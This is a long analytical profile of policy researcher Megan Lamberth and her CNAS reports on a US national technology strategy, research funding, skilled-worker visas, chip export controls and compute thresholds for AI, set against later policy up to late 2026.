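# Megan Lamberth's career and published work on AI and national security

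## Education, posts at CNAS and later positions

Megan Lamberth is an American policy researcher who writes on technology and national security, especially what the United States government should do about artificial intelligence (AI). She published most of her work while at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy. She joined its Technology and National Security Program in 2019 and left as an associate fellow. In her CNAS publications, she argues for a national technology strategy, government support for the American chip industry and early diplomatic work on limits to military AI. She wrote most of them with colleagues, mainly Martijn Rasser and Paul Scharre.

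### Education and the Aspen fellowship

Lamberth earned a BA in criminal justice at Sam Houston State University in Texas and an MA in international affairs at Texas A&M University's Bush School of Government and Public Service, according to her undated profile on the CNAS website. She completed the master's in May 2018, with a concentration in US foreign policy and the Middle East, according to her contributor page at the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank.

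According to her profile on The Org, a commercial site for company organisation charts, Lamberth also took Middle Eastern studies as an undergraduate, had Arabic lessons at a language institute in Amman, and received a certificate in March 2018 that rated her spoken Arabic "Intermediate High". The profile also lists two research jobs from her student years, one in 2016 at the WomanStats Project, which compiles data on the position of women around the world, and one starting in 2017 at the Bush School. Lamberth came to technology policy from foreign affairs, as did Rasser, whose degrees are in anthropology and security studies.

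Her next post, in 2018, was a Brent Scowcroft fellowship at the Aspen Strategy Group, the Aspen Institute's foreign-policy forum. According to CNAS, she mainly helped plan and run the group's Summer Workshop and two sessions of the Aspen Ministers Forum.

### CNAS and the turn to China

Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in February 2007. It is a tax-exempt nonprofit that produces research for policymakers. It takes no institutional positions, so a report's conclusions are its authors' alone. Lamberth worked on the technology program's national technology strategy project, which started from the premise that the United States is in a long-term technology competition with China. According to CNAS, the project's subjects included supply chains, 5G and 6G networks, industrial policy, research funding and joint technology policy with allies, and Lamberth specialised in skilled labour,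 research spending and building norms.

Before Lamberth joined CNAS, the National Security Strategy of 2017 and the National Defense Strategy of 2018 had put competition between states ahead of terrorism as the chief concern of American security policy. Congress then passed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, the annual defence policy law, which created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body to advise on the country's AI needs. The act also called for an independent assessment of the conditions in the Indo-Pacific that the defence strategy would need to succeed. CNAS staff wrote that assessment, which was one of Lamberth's first credits at the think tank.

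In *Rising to the China Challenge*, Ratner, Kliman and colleagues (2019) went well beyond the military question Congress had asked. They argued that the contest with China, unlike the Cold War, would not be mainly military, and that deterrence would be necessary but insufficient. Their nearly one hundred recommendations cover seven areas: conventional deterrence, technology, economic power, diplomacy, ideology, digital freedom and the training of people with the right skills. Technology matters in several of these areas because, in their account, it contributes to both economic and military strength. They saw China "racing ahead" in AI, quantum computing and genomics.

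The assessment is hawkish, with some limits. It calls on Washington to make China an organising principle of foreign policy and to accept a period of greater tension, substantial expense and less economic openness. It also argues that the United States can no longer aim for uncontested dominance in the region, and that any openly anti-China alliance would fail because countries there see China, to differing degrees, as both an economic opportunity and an unavoidable neighbour. It recommends staying open to cooperation with China on climate change, public health and nonproliferation.

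In CNAS's *Taking the Helm* (2021), which makes the case for a national technology strategy, Rasser and Lamberth called China's lead in 5G wireless a wake-up call for American policymakers. Beijing had prepared years earlier and backed the equipment maker Huawei, which won an outsized share of the world market. The pandemic then exposed how far American firms depended on distant suppliers. By July 2021, many proposals for a technology strategy were in circulation. Another CNAS report in the same series (2021) said that almost all of them cited a rising China to make their case, and that too many "get lost in the noise".

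This account of the period comes mostly from people whose work was to argue that the competition was urgent. A grant from the US Air Force's Office of Commercial and Economic Analysis paid for *Taking the Helm*. The Air Force had a stake in research on how to outcompete China, though that does not make the argument wrong.

### From research assistant to associate fellow

Lamberth was a research assistant, research associate and associate fellow at CNAS between 2019 and 2023, according to The Org. Dated publications show that she was a research assistant in December 2019 and a research associate by 13 January 2021. She was later promoted to associate fellow, but no public source records the date.

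In American think tanks, a research assistant usually supports senior staff's projects, a research associate does the same with more independence, and an associate fellow is expected to develop his or her own work. The title page of *Rising to the China Challenge* shows how this hierarchy could work at CNAS. All thirteen named authors were executives, senior fellows or adjunct senior fellows. Six contributors of lower rank, including Lamberth, are listed below them after the word "with", and two of the six were already associate fellows. The page does not link names to chapters, so Lamberth's share of the text is unknown.

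In the same month, however, Lamberth was a full author of CNAS's *The American AI Century* (2019), which recommends ways to keep the United States ahead in AI, although she was still a research assistant. The report cites an article she wrote alone for C4ISRNET, a defence technology publication, in February 2019, within a year of leaving graduate school. The article covered the AI strategies that the White House and the Defense Department had just released.

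### The co-authors

Lamberth's most frequent co-author is Martijn Rasser. He had been an intelligence officer and analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency, then chief of staff at the investment research firm Muddy Waters Capital and director of analysis at Kyndi, an AI start-up. He became a senior fellow at CNAS in 2019, the year Lamberth arrived. On 28 June 2021, CNAS put him in charge of the technology program, as it announced in *Martijn Rasser Named Director of the Technology and National Security Program* (2021). Lamberth worked in that program, and he ran it during her last years there.

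Paul Scharre held that directorship in December 2019, when both of them worked on *The American AI Century*. By June 2021 he was CNAS's vice president and director of studies, and he later became executive vice president. He and Lamberth have written together about arms control, a subject he had already covered in his King's College London doctoral thesis on autonomous weapons and stability.

Her other co-authors included Ainikki Riikonen, a fellow research assistant in 2019 who also contributed to the assessment for Congress. Michael Horowitz, an adjunct senior fellow, and Chelsea Guo, an intern, also co-wrote *The American AI Century*. Lamberth and Rasser wrote on industrial policy with Hannah Kelley and Ryan Johnson, and produced a report on supply chains with Johnson and Henry Wu. *Lighting the Path*, a report on transatlantic technology policy, has the longest byline, with seven names,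 including Carisa Nietsche, Emily Kilcrease, Emily Jin and Alexandra Seymour. CNAS files that report under three of its research programs, which probably explains the number.

### Main publications

The table below includes "A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence", an article on the final report of the AI commission that Congress had created. It appears on Defense One's archive pages for both *Megan Lamberth* and *Martijn Rasser*, so they evidently wrote it together. CNAS (2021) dates it to 1 March 2021.

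CNAS's listings show no dates for the last five items, but her profile there seems to run from newest to oldest. If so, *Lighting the Path* and the commentary on the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip manufacturing, came before CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), and "Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence" came after it.

| Date | Publication | Co-authors | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
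| 27 February 2019 | "The White House and Defense Department unveiled AI strategies. Now what?" | None | Article, C4ISRNET |
| December 2019 | *Rising to the China Challenge* | Contributor, with five others, to a report by thirteen authors | Assessment for Congress |
| 17 December 2019 | *The American AI Century* | Rasser, Riikonen, Guo, Horowitz, Scharre | Report |
| 13 January 2021 | *Taking the Helm* | Rasser | Report |
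| 1 March 2021 | "A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence" | Rasser | Article, Defense One |
| 12 October 2022 | *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* | Scharre | Report |
| Undated | *The Tangled Web We Wove* | Rasser, Johnson, Wu | Report |
| Undated | *Reboot* | Rasser, Kelley, Johnson | Report |
| Undated | *Lighting the Path* | Nietsche, Jin, Kelley, Kilcrease, Rasser, Seymour | Report |
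| Undated | "Chips Act Gives Hope to U.S. Semiconductor Industry" | None | Commentary |
| Undated | "Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence" | Scharre | Article |

She has the sole byline on only two of the eleven items, and both are short. CNAS also lists War on the Rocks, Slate, Politico, The Guardian and the Associated Press among the outlets that have carried her commentary and analysis.

### The Air Force, Datenna and the date of departure

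The evidence for what Lamberth did next is thinner. A profile on The Org, dating from December 2024 at the latest, lists two posts that CNAS does not mention. The first is a 2022 position as an "Integration Fellow" in the Air Force's Studies and Analysis department. This is probably the office described in *Rowayne “Wayne” Schatz Jr*, AFCEA NOVA's conference biography of its director. He answers to the Secretary and the Chief of Staff of the Air Force for the quality of the service's analyses, which inform decisions about present and future fighting capabilities. It is unclear what an integration fellow does there.

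The second post is associate director of strategy and analysis at Datenna, which sells open-source intelligence on China, drawn from material that anyone may lawfully obtain. Datenna has offices in Eindhoven, the Netherlands, and Alexandria, Virginia, and its customers are mainly governments. Its database covers Chinese companies, research institutes, patents and state research funding, and clients use it to trace links between business, universities and the defence industry. By July 2026, Datenna (2026) was advertising more than a billion data points on over 45 million Chinese companies.

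No statement from Datenna confirms that Lamberth worked there, but it is plausible, because former CNAS colleagues also joined the company. Rasser was managing director of its American arm by April 2023, according to USCC's *Martijn Rasser* (2023), a biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. He still held the post in March 2024, according to Datenna's *Welcoming our new Supervisory Board* (2024). Emily Jin, who co-wrote *Lighting the Path*, went from CNAS to Datenna as a China analyst, according to *Emily Jin* on the website of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). Rasser has since become senior director for economy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, according to ITIF's *Martijn Rasser*.

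The Org and CNAS agree on Lamberth's degrees, Aspen fellowship and final rank. However, The Org gives 2017 as the start of her career and then lists a 2016 job as her next one, which suggests that nobody checked the text closely.

Only The Org gives a date for Lamberth's departure from CNAS, which it puts in 2023. CNAS's website labels her a "Former Associate Fellow" beside a publication of October 2022, but this does not show that she had left by then, because CNAS evidently updates the labels on old publications. The web page of *The American AI Century* gives her the same label, although that report came out in December 2019, when she was a research assistant and would stay at CNAS for more than another year.

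The Air Force fellowship is a better reason for doubt. If it was full-time, she may have stopped working at CNAS during 2022 and kept the title for some months. If it was part-time or a secondment, the overlap doesn't suggest that she left early. The Org lists years without months, so its dates can't resolve the question. For now, 2023 is the best available date for her departure, based on one commercial profile. Her current post is not established, because the Datenna listing dates from December 2024 at the latest and no later source lists her there or elsewhere.

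## The case for a national technology strategy

Lamberth and Rasser use "national technology strategy" to mean a single government framework for planning, carrying out and updating technology policy, including research funding, visas, trade controls and alliances. The idea grew out of a narrower project on AI.

### From an AI plan to a technology strategy

*The American AI Century*, which CNAS published in December 2019, lists recommendations and gives brief reasons for them. Its six authors built on the Trump administration's AI policy, chiefly an executive order of February 2019, but objected that the White House had set no budget targets and relied on industry to keep the country's lead. They attributed that lead to public investment decades earlier, including in the research behind the transistor and the internet.

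They asked Congress to raise federal spending on AI research to $25 billion a year by fiscal 2025, to admit more skilled foreigners, and to pay for AI teaching in schools and computing time at universities. They also wanted better defences against espionage, controls on chipmaking equipment, a common federal definition of AI and a permanent effort to track its progress abroad.

Thirteen months later, Rasser and Lamberth extended the argument to technology as a whole in *Taking the Helm*, also for CNAS. They described American policy as "reactive and disjointed". The government had published a strategy for critical and emerging technologies in October 2020, but they found that it contained no guidance on implementation and no means of enforcement. Nothing connected the separate measures on AI, quantum science and 5G. Most recent action had been defensive, such as tariffs and bans on Chinese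 firms, while research spending stayed flat as a share of GDP and visas became harder to get.

Their remedy has four pillars:

- **Promote:** more money for research, education and digital infrastructure, and easier immigration for skilled workers.
- **Protect:** export controls, investment screening, counterintelligence and safer supply chains.
- **Partner:** joint research centres, cooperation on technical standards and a formal technology alliance of like-minded countries.
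- **Plan:** regular reviews of the strategy's goals and assumptions, backed by permanent forecasting staff.

Rasser and Lamberth thought it unrealistic for the United States to lead in every field, since China could commit more people and money than the United States could alone. They chose not to list priority technologies and instead proposed four levels of ambition for officials to apply. The country should have the world's most advanced capabilities in some fields, such as microelectronics, AI and quantum computing, and be among the best in others, perhaps telecommunications and biotechnology. In a third group, it could let other countries go first and then back whatever looked promising. The fourth level was basic research across all disciplines, to guard against surprises.

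They gave no example for the third group, which is a gap because telling an industry that it may fall behind is probably the hardest decision such a strategy would require.

### Research spending

The case for more research money rests on two declines. The American share of world research and development (R&D) spending fell from nearly 70 percent in 1960 to 28 percent in 2018, and federal R&D spending fell from about 1.2 percent of GDP in 1976 to around 0.7 percent in 2018. (Elsewhere in *Taking the Helm*, the 28 percent figure belongs to 2016, as it does in *The American AI Century*.)

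The first decline is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because a country's share can fall when others start spending more. China accounted for 31 percent of the growth in world R&D between 2000 and 2015, and the United States for 19 percent. The second decline, which reflects choices made in Washington, matters more to the argument because the federal government is the largest funder of basic research, which companies have less reason to pay for.

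Rasser and Lamberth wanted federal R&D spending to reach at least 2 percent of GDP by 2030, and public and private R&D spending together to reach at least 4.5 percent. U.S. GDP passed $30 trillion in 2025. At $30 trillion, those targets come to $600 billion and $1.35 trillion a year.

Total American R&D spending was $892 billion in 2022 and an estimated $940 billion in 2023, according to figures from the government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics cited in Mazarr's *A Networked Leapfrog Strategy to Recapture Technology Leadership* (2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND. CNAS's *From Plan to Action* (2021), the third report in the technology strategy series, says the federal government pays for less than a quarter of the total. At that share, federal spending in 2023 was below $235 billion. To meet the target, Congress would have to spend more than two and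 a half times as much, adding at least $365 billion a year. Total spending was much closer to its goal, at about 3.4 percent of GDP in 2023.

The 2019 target of $25 billion for AI was modest by comparison. The authors estimated that it was five times the federal AI research budget for fiscal year 2020 but less than 19 percent of the total federal R&D budget request for that year. They noted that NASA spent an average of $37.7 billion a year, adjusted for inflation, during the Apollo period.

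Private investment has since made it harder to argue that AI as a whole is short of funds. American firms invested an estimated $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, almost twelve times the Chinese figure, according to CNAS's *Securing America's AI Future* (2025). Public money may still be needed for risky basic research, where the 2019 paper recommended spending most of it.

*Taking the Helm* also proposes a National Research Cloud, a shared pool of computing power and data that the government owns or pays for. It addresses the cost of computing. *The American AI Century* puts the computing bill for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, at around $35 million, far beyond a university department's budget.

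Rasser and Lamberth credited the idea to Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI and noted a similar recommendation from the National Security Commission on AI. Congress had already ordered a task force to plan such a resource, in a law that took effect on 1 January 2021, twelve days before their report came out.

### Foreign talent and espionage

The immigration proposals are the most detailed part of both reports. Most concern the H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers sponsored by an American employer. Congress caps new H-1Bs at 85,000 a year, including 20,000 set aside for people with graduate degrees, and employers filed 199,000 applications in 2018. *The American AI Century* proposed raising the general cap, removing the cap for people with graduate degrees and reserving a share of visas for small firms. It also proposed adding AI specialists to the Labor Department's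 Schedule A, a list of occupations with a recognised shortage of American workers. Employers hiring for a listed occupation can skip the first step in sponsoring someone for permanent residence.

Their most original proposal is a ten-year visa programme. The FBI and the State Department would vet foreign students admitted to approved AI-related graduate courses, and the students would promise to work in the field in the United States for at least ten years. On graduating, they would get a conditional green card valid with any American employer, and after nine years they could apply to make it permanent or to become citizens. They would not need an employer's sponsorship, which start-ups often cannot afford. In *Taking the Helm*, Rasser and Lamberth extended the scheme from AI to technology in general.

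The authors' evidence of a shortage of AI specialists is uneven. They conceded that its exact size is hard to establish and relied on figures from related fields, such as more than 300,000 unfilled cyber jobs. The case for keeping foreigners already in the country is stronger, because foreign nationals made up more than half of America's top AI talent.

Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said in July 2019 that no country posed a more severe counterintelligence threat than China, and that the bureau had around 1,000 investigations into attempted theft of American intellectual property. He had also called China's efforts a "whole of society threat", which dismayed many universities. Lee Bollinger, then president of Columbia University, objected that monitoring foreign-born students "is antithetical to who we are".

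The authors proposed screening visa applicants for specific risks instead of nationality. Consular officials would check whether an applicant had money from the Chinese government or military, or unusually specific research interests in defence technology. Researchers from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) would be barred. An Australian study estimated that China had sent 500 of them to the United States since 2007. The authors also wanted the FBI to revive an advisory board through which it had discussed such threats with universities until the board was disbanded in 2018.

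This is a sensible compromise, but the screening would be difficult. The authors acknowledged that AI has both civilian and military uses, which makes a suspicious research interest hard to tell from an ordinary one. Screening for Chinese government funding is also a broad test, since the state funds many ordinary students abroad. In *Taking the Helm*, Rasser and Lamberth praised the Trump administration's plan to refuse visas to Chinese nationals with direct ties to PLA-affiliated universities, and mentioned four researchers whom prosecutors had charged with lying about such ties. The Justice Department moved to drop all four cases in July 2021.

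This part of the report is also in tension with its third pillar. Rasser and Lamberth called competition for talent a "true zero-sum game", in which every researcher who stays away benefits another country. Yet they proposed a network in which scientists from allied countries could live and work in one another's laboratories. If the allies are pooling their strength, the group loses little when an engineer chooses Toronto over Boston.

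American policy has since moved away from these proposals. On 19 September 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation requiring a $100,000 payment with new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country, initially for twelve months. In February 2026, a Homeland Security rule replaced the random draw for H-1Bs with one weighted toward higher-paid jobs. The cap is still 85,000. A large fee most burdens the small firms that Lamberth and her co-authors wanted to reserve visas for. Weighting by pay is closer to their aim of attracting the most skilled workers, but it disadvantages new graduates.

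### The AI commission and the European allies

The commission published its final report on 1 March 2021. Lamberth and Rasser welcomed it the same day in *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (Defense One, 2021), calling it the "opening salvo" of a national technology strategy. They highlighted its proposal for a Technology Competitiveness Council, a White House body with its own head that would write and run such a strategy, and its plan for an "AI-ready" Defense Department by 2025. They predicted that the report's judgments on autonomous weapons would be its most controversial part.

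The commissioners wanted the Defense Department to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research, non-defence federal funding for AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, and federal R&D of all kinds to reach 1 percent of GDP. Lamberth and Rasser described this as the boldest yet of a growing number of calls for more AI research funding. Seven weeks earlier, however, they had called for federal R&D to reach 2 percent of GDP.

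The article does not criticize any recommendation or mention that Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, had written the foreword to *The American AI Century*. In April 2021, Seapower (2021) quoted Work as saying, "We do not have a strategy to win the competition," and adding that the country also lacked the resources to carry one out.

CNAS's *Lighting the Path* (2022) focused on the alliance pillar. Lamberth and her co-authors argued that the United States and Europe needed a joint technology strategy and did not have one. Unlike *Taking the Helm*, which had left priorities open, the paper named seven areas for cooperation: AI, biotechnology, clean energy, communications technology, quantum science, semiconductors and the setting of technical standards.

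The report began with disputes between the United States and Europe, which CNAS (2022) listed in its announcement as digital sovereignty (Europe's wish to control its own data and digital infrastructure), antitrust, China policy and privacy. On privacy, the report gave much of the responsibility to the United States. It argued that Europe was well ahead in turning its views into law, while the United States had a patchwork of laws and little influence abroad, so Congress should pass a national privacy law. For AI, it proposed joint regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under official supervision. It also called for the technical standards behind the EU's AI Act to be compatible with those behind the voluntary risk framework from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology.

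The advice to deal with disagreements first remains sound, mainly because the disagreements continue. In *Digital Sovereignty*, Burwell and Propp (2026) cite an August 2025 dispute in which the EU responded to pressure from Trump by calling technology regulation its "sovereign right". Congress has still not passed a general privacy law.

### One strategy or separate laws

Many economists doubt that governments should steer technology at all. Rasser and Lamberth discussed Charles Schultze, formerly President Carter's chief economic adviser, who criticised attempts to protect jobs in declining industries and to direct individual firms' business. They also cited Shanta Devarajan, an economist writing for the Brookings Institution, on how industrial policy fails.

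They agreed that such interventions are flawed, but wrote that they were instead proposing public investment in research, education and infrastructure, with tax and immigration rules to support it. Universities and companies would compete for the money, so officials would not have to pick winners.

That answers the objection about firms better than the objection about fields. Someone would still have to decide which technologies, such as quantum computing, deserve the top level of ambition, and could choose wrongly. Rasser and Lamberth also allowed for direct intervention in a key industry "in special circumstances", but did not say how to recognise them.

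US history gives mixed support to the idea of a single framework. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress and the Eisenhower administration created NASA, set up the defence research agency now called DARPA and paid for science education. These were separate measures, and some had been in preparation for years. Later successes, such as the 1980 Bayh-Dole Act, which let universities own inventions made with federal money, were also separate laws. These examples are evidence that steady public funding can pay off, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a master plan would have produced more.

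The better argument for one framework is that the policies depend on one another. A research budget achieves less if the graduates it trains cannot get visas, and export controls work poorly if allies keep selling the same goods. Mazarr lends this argument some support, finding that the outcome of technology competitions depends on the interaction of many factors, so a boost to one may have little measurable effect. However, coordination also adds bureaucracy, and *From Plan to Action* recommends at least five new offices, centres or coordinating groups across the Commerce Department, the State Department and the intelligence agencies.

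The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was the closest thing to a test of Lamberth's proposals. Officials wrote the 23-page document over 180 days, according to *Trump's Plan for AI* from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Its more than 90 actions fall under three pillars, which Fox News listed as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Like Lamberth's proposals, it supports shared research computing and calls for work with allies. But it covers only AI, sets no research target as a share of GDP and has no programme for recruiting foreign talent. Its stated aim is also more sweeping. The text reproduced by CNAS (2025) describes a race for "global dominance", whereas Rasser and Lamberth accepted that the country could not lead in everything.

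In November 2025, researchers at CNAS (2025) called the plan an ambitious foundation but a "high-level blueprint" that left open questions about implementation and legal authority. Rasser and Lamberth had assessed the 2020 strategy similarly. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) were still working out what a comprehensive AI strategy would need.

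Mazarr's January 2026 paper challenges *Taking the Helm* more fundamentally. He argues that China's manufacturing scale, state funding and supply chains are now too strong for the United States to "muscle back into the lead" with new investment. He would instead fund thousands of experiments in next-generation technologies, such as successors to silicon chips and solar cells, to try to make China's advantages obsolete. An American fund of $50 billion to $100 billion could double or triple if allies joined.

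He considers spending the money instead on general R&D, science education and scholarships for foreign researchers, which make up much of Rasser and Lamberth's first pillar. He answers that incremental gains won't be enough and that the returns on education are hard to quantify. The second point is weak, because the returns on breakthroughs that nobody has made yet are even harder to quantify. He also says that the approaches are compatible and that his fund could help bring in foreign applicants. He and Lamberth largely agree on allies and basic research.

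None of this establishes that Lamberth's work influenced later policy. CNAS sent the White House advice on the Action Plan in *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri and Depp, 2025), but that was about two years after she left, and it doesn't show that the White House followed the advice. Mazarr's reference list includes none of her reports.

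## Chips, export controls and industrial policy

Factories that make advanced chips depend on machines that only a few countries can build. In their 2021 CNAS report, *Taking the Helm*, Rasser and Lamberth advised Washington to work with its allies to restrict exports of these machines to China, but not to restrict exports of finished chips. They wrote that most chips are commodity items and that selling them to China "can be done without impairing U.S. national security".

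They gave three reasons. Chip sales earn American companies money, China has less incentive to build its own industry while it can buy what it needs, and its subsidised manufacturers cannot compete unfairly without the best machines. More generally, they thought export controls worked best when used to hinder a country's efforts to make a technology itself, and worked poorly as sanctions over the long term. They wanted the government to use controls sparingly, and usually with allies because the United States rarely has enough influence alone.

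Rasser and Lamberth's second reason, that a ban on chips pushes China to make its own, also counts against their proposal, because a ban on chipmaking machines should have the same effect. The proposal holds up only if the machines are much harder to copy than the chips, which is plausible, but they did not argue this.

### *Reboot* and government intervention

In 2022 Lamberth turned her attention to American industry. CNAS lists her as first author of *The Tangled Web We Wove*, a report on supply chains published that March, which begins, "The pendulum of globalization has swung too far."

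Two months later, Lamberth, Rasser, Kelley and Johnson set out a framework for American industrial policy in CNAS's *Reboot* (2022). They did not blame companies for moving factories abroad, because tax law and retirement plans rewarded shareholder returns over expensive long-term investment. But they argued that companies left to themselves do not provide everything the national interest requires, and that only governments can take some of the necessary actions. They wanted closer government involvement "within the confines of free market principles".

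The framework consists of six actions:

1. The president should explain what winning the competition with China would mean.
2. A government-wide task force should choose measures of success, and Congress should fund continuing research on whether the policies work.
3. Government should align its interests with industry's by funding research in priority fields.
4. A new deputy national security adviser for technology competition should adjust policy as conditions change.
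5. Officials should accept that some high-risk research will fail.
6. The United States should work with allies and train a large cadre of "tech diplomats".

The executive summary justifies government intervention but offers no test for when it is warranted. The closest thing to such a test is a historical case in *Taking the Helm*. America's share of world semiconductor production fell from 60 percent in the 1970s to below 40 percent by the late 1980s, as Japanese firms increased theirs. In 1987 the government joined with SEMATECH, a consortium of 14 American chip companies. DARPA gave it about $870 million over eight years, and the companies matched that amount. By the mid-1990s the American industry was again a world leader.

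The SEMATECH case suggests some conditions for government intervention: the industry is important, it is measurably losing ground to foreign rivals, and its companies are willing to pay half the cost. Rasser and Lamberth did not state these as rules, and they conceded that SEMATECH's exact effect is hard to measure.

The two reports also disagree about history. According to CNAS's announcement, *Reboot* describes a hands-off "Cold War approach" that suited a Soviet rival cut off from the world economy but does not suit China. In the earlier report, *Taking the Helm*, Rasser and Lamberth describe a Cold War government that paid for nearly 70 percent of American research and development by the 1960s, and they date the hands-off period from the 1980s. Their account is better supported, and it makes industrial policy look less like a break with the past.

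*Reboot* was the first report in a series that the US Air Force partly funded, according to CNAS's project page, *U.S. National Industrial Policy Strategy*. The historian Chris Miller wrote the volume on semiconductors, *Rewire* (2022), and was more sceptical of government's abilities. He argued that simply putting money into a chip industry has rarely worked, and that officials are unlikely to pick winning firms as well as the market does. Military and space orders gave the first integrated circuits a market, but neither of their two inventors was working on a government contract. Miller favoured spending on skilled workers, research and prototypes. On trade, he agreed with the 2021 advice and extended it, calling for deeper controls with allies on chipmaking equipment and its components.

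### The CHIPS Act

President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on 9 August 2022, and CNAS (2022) published comments from five of its researchers that day. Lamberth's comment is a single paragraph, almost all of it praise. She wrote that there was "a lot to be excited about" and mentioned the $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, but she was "especially interested" in the $11 billion for the Commerce Department to create 20 regional technology hubs in places that are not already leading technology centres. She noted that the Biden administration had long wanted such hubs, and she thought they could bring jobs, ideas and growth to new parts of the country.

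Her only caution is the phrase "If carried out effectively". She did not mention China, export controls or the risk of wasted subsidies. Her colleagues raised some of these points. Emily Kilcrease welcomed limits on what subsidised firms could invest in China, and Carisa Nietsche warned of a subsidy race with Europe. Rasser pointed out that Congress still had to appropriate money for the research programmes it had authorised, a caution that would have improved Lamberth's paragraph.

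CNAS's profile of Lamberth lists "Chips Act Gives Hope to U.S. Semiconductor Industry" under her name, but it is a National Defense Magazine news story by the journalist Meredith Roaten. Roaten (2022) quoted Lamberth on the war in Ukraine. The United States was sending large weapons packages, Lamberth said, "and chips are required to build back those stockpiles". Without this story, her 2019 article for C4ISRNET is the only full-length piece among her main publications that she wrote alone.

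### The compute strategy of 2023

In October 2022 the US government went well beyond the 2021 advice by restricting exports to China of chipmaking equipment and also of advanced AI chips, including chips made in other countries with American equipment. The following year, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre treated those controls as a first step. They noted that the government was using subsidies and export controls "often without a clear sense of what the policy goals are", and proposed that the goal should be lasting control over access to compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models.

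Developers train the leading models on thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. Chips are physical objects that a government can count and withhold, unlike software. Lamberth and Scharre argued that restrictions would work even if some chips leaked through, because a banned buyer would need to collect a great many of them. Their strategy has six parts:

1. Constrain China's production of advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands must take part, because the two countries and the United States together control 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment.
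2. Keep American companies dominant at the chokepoints of the supply chain, with priority for leading-edge manufacturing at home.
3. Track controlled chips, so that banned buyers cannot accumulate them.
4. Keep Chinese firms dependent on computing that uses American technology, so that Washington can limit how much they get.
5. Put export controls on some trained models, and make companies protect their models from theft.
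6. Regulate large-scale computing inside the United States. Developers would report large training runs, and cloud providers would have to keep out prohibited users.

Controls on equipment, cooperation with allies and the fear of pushing China towards self-sufficiency all carry over from 2021. The main change concerns finished chips, which in 2021 were goods that the United States could safely sell. By 2023, the most advanced chips were the main means of control. Parts five and six are also new, because they would regulate American AI developers and cloud companies as well as hardware exports.

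The 2022 controls covered only an estimated 1 percent of the Chinese chip market and the 2021 advice still applied to the rest, so the change is smaller than it looks. It is also unclear how much Lamberth herself changed her mind, since she wrote the first text with Rasser and the second with Scharre.

Parts one and four are in tension. A Chinese company that cannot buy the best American chips has a strong reason to stop depending on American technology. Lamberth and Scharre warned of this danger, particularly with restrictions on AI chips. They expected the problem to grow because a fixed limit covers more of the market as today's leading chips become ordinary. China imports more than $400 billion worth of chips a year, so foreign equipment makers have good reason to redesign their machines without American parts. The article does not settle how strict the controls should be.

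### What happens to a fixed threshold

Several of these proposals rely on a compute threshold, a set amount of computing above which the rules apply. Any such threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Lamberth and Scharre cited research that found the compute needed for a given level of performance on ImageNet, a database used to test image recognition, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021.

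Three years contain four nine-month periods, so the compute required falls to one half, one quarter, one eighth and finally one sixteenth. If C₀ is the compute needed at the start, the amount needed after t months is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/9).

Suppose a government restricts training runs above 1,600 units because a worrying capability requires that much compute. Three years later, a developer can reach the same capability with 100 units. To keep restricting such runs, the government would have to cut the threshold by about 60 percent every year. The rule would then apply to many smaller companies and universities that it originally didn't cover.

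Lamberth and Scharre reported that the compute used to train the largest models was doubling every ten months, or increasing about twelvefold in three years. A fixed threshold therefore becomes stricter for frontier developers as more of their new models exceed it. It also stops covering capabilities that were at the frontier a few years earlier, so it can delay their spread but not prevent it.

Efficiency gains also weaken the argument that a system that lets some smuggled chips through is good enough. If a project that once needed 1,600 smuggled chips now needs 100, customs officers will find it much harder to stop. The ImageNet rate may not hold for language models, and a slower rate would lengthen the delay. Lamberth and Scharre acknowledged that efficiency gains could undermine compute controls, but they did not propose a schedule for revising the thresholds.

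### Whether chip controls hold China back

Lamberth and Scharre wrote that the 2022 controls, if successful, would "effectively lock China out of the most advanced AI capabilities". By that standard the controls have failed, because at the end of 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind the strongest American models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the leading open-weight model on 3 December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

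A lag of some months could still mean that the controls slow China down, since nobody knows how large the lag would be without them. The lag also doesn't show which chips Chinese developers used. They may have bought the chips before the rules tightened, rented them abroad, smuggled them or made them at home, and only the last would be a sign of self-sufficiency.

The evidence of smuggling has improved. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, December 2026). Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company (Newsweek, December 2026). Smuggling strengthens the case for better tracking,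 the third part of the 2023 strategy. It also suggests that some buyers still think American chips are worth the risk, which would be odd if Chinese substitutes were as good and as plentiful.

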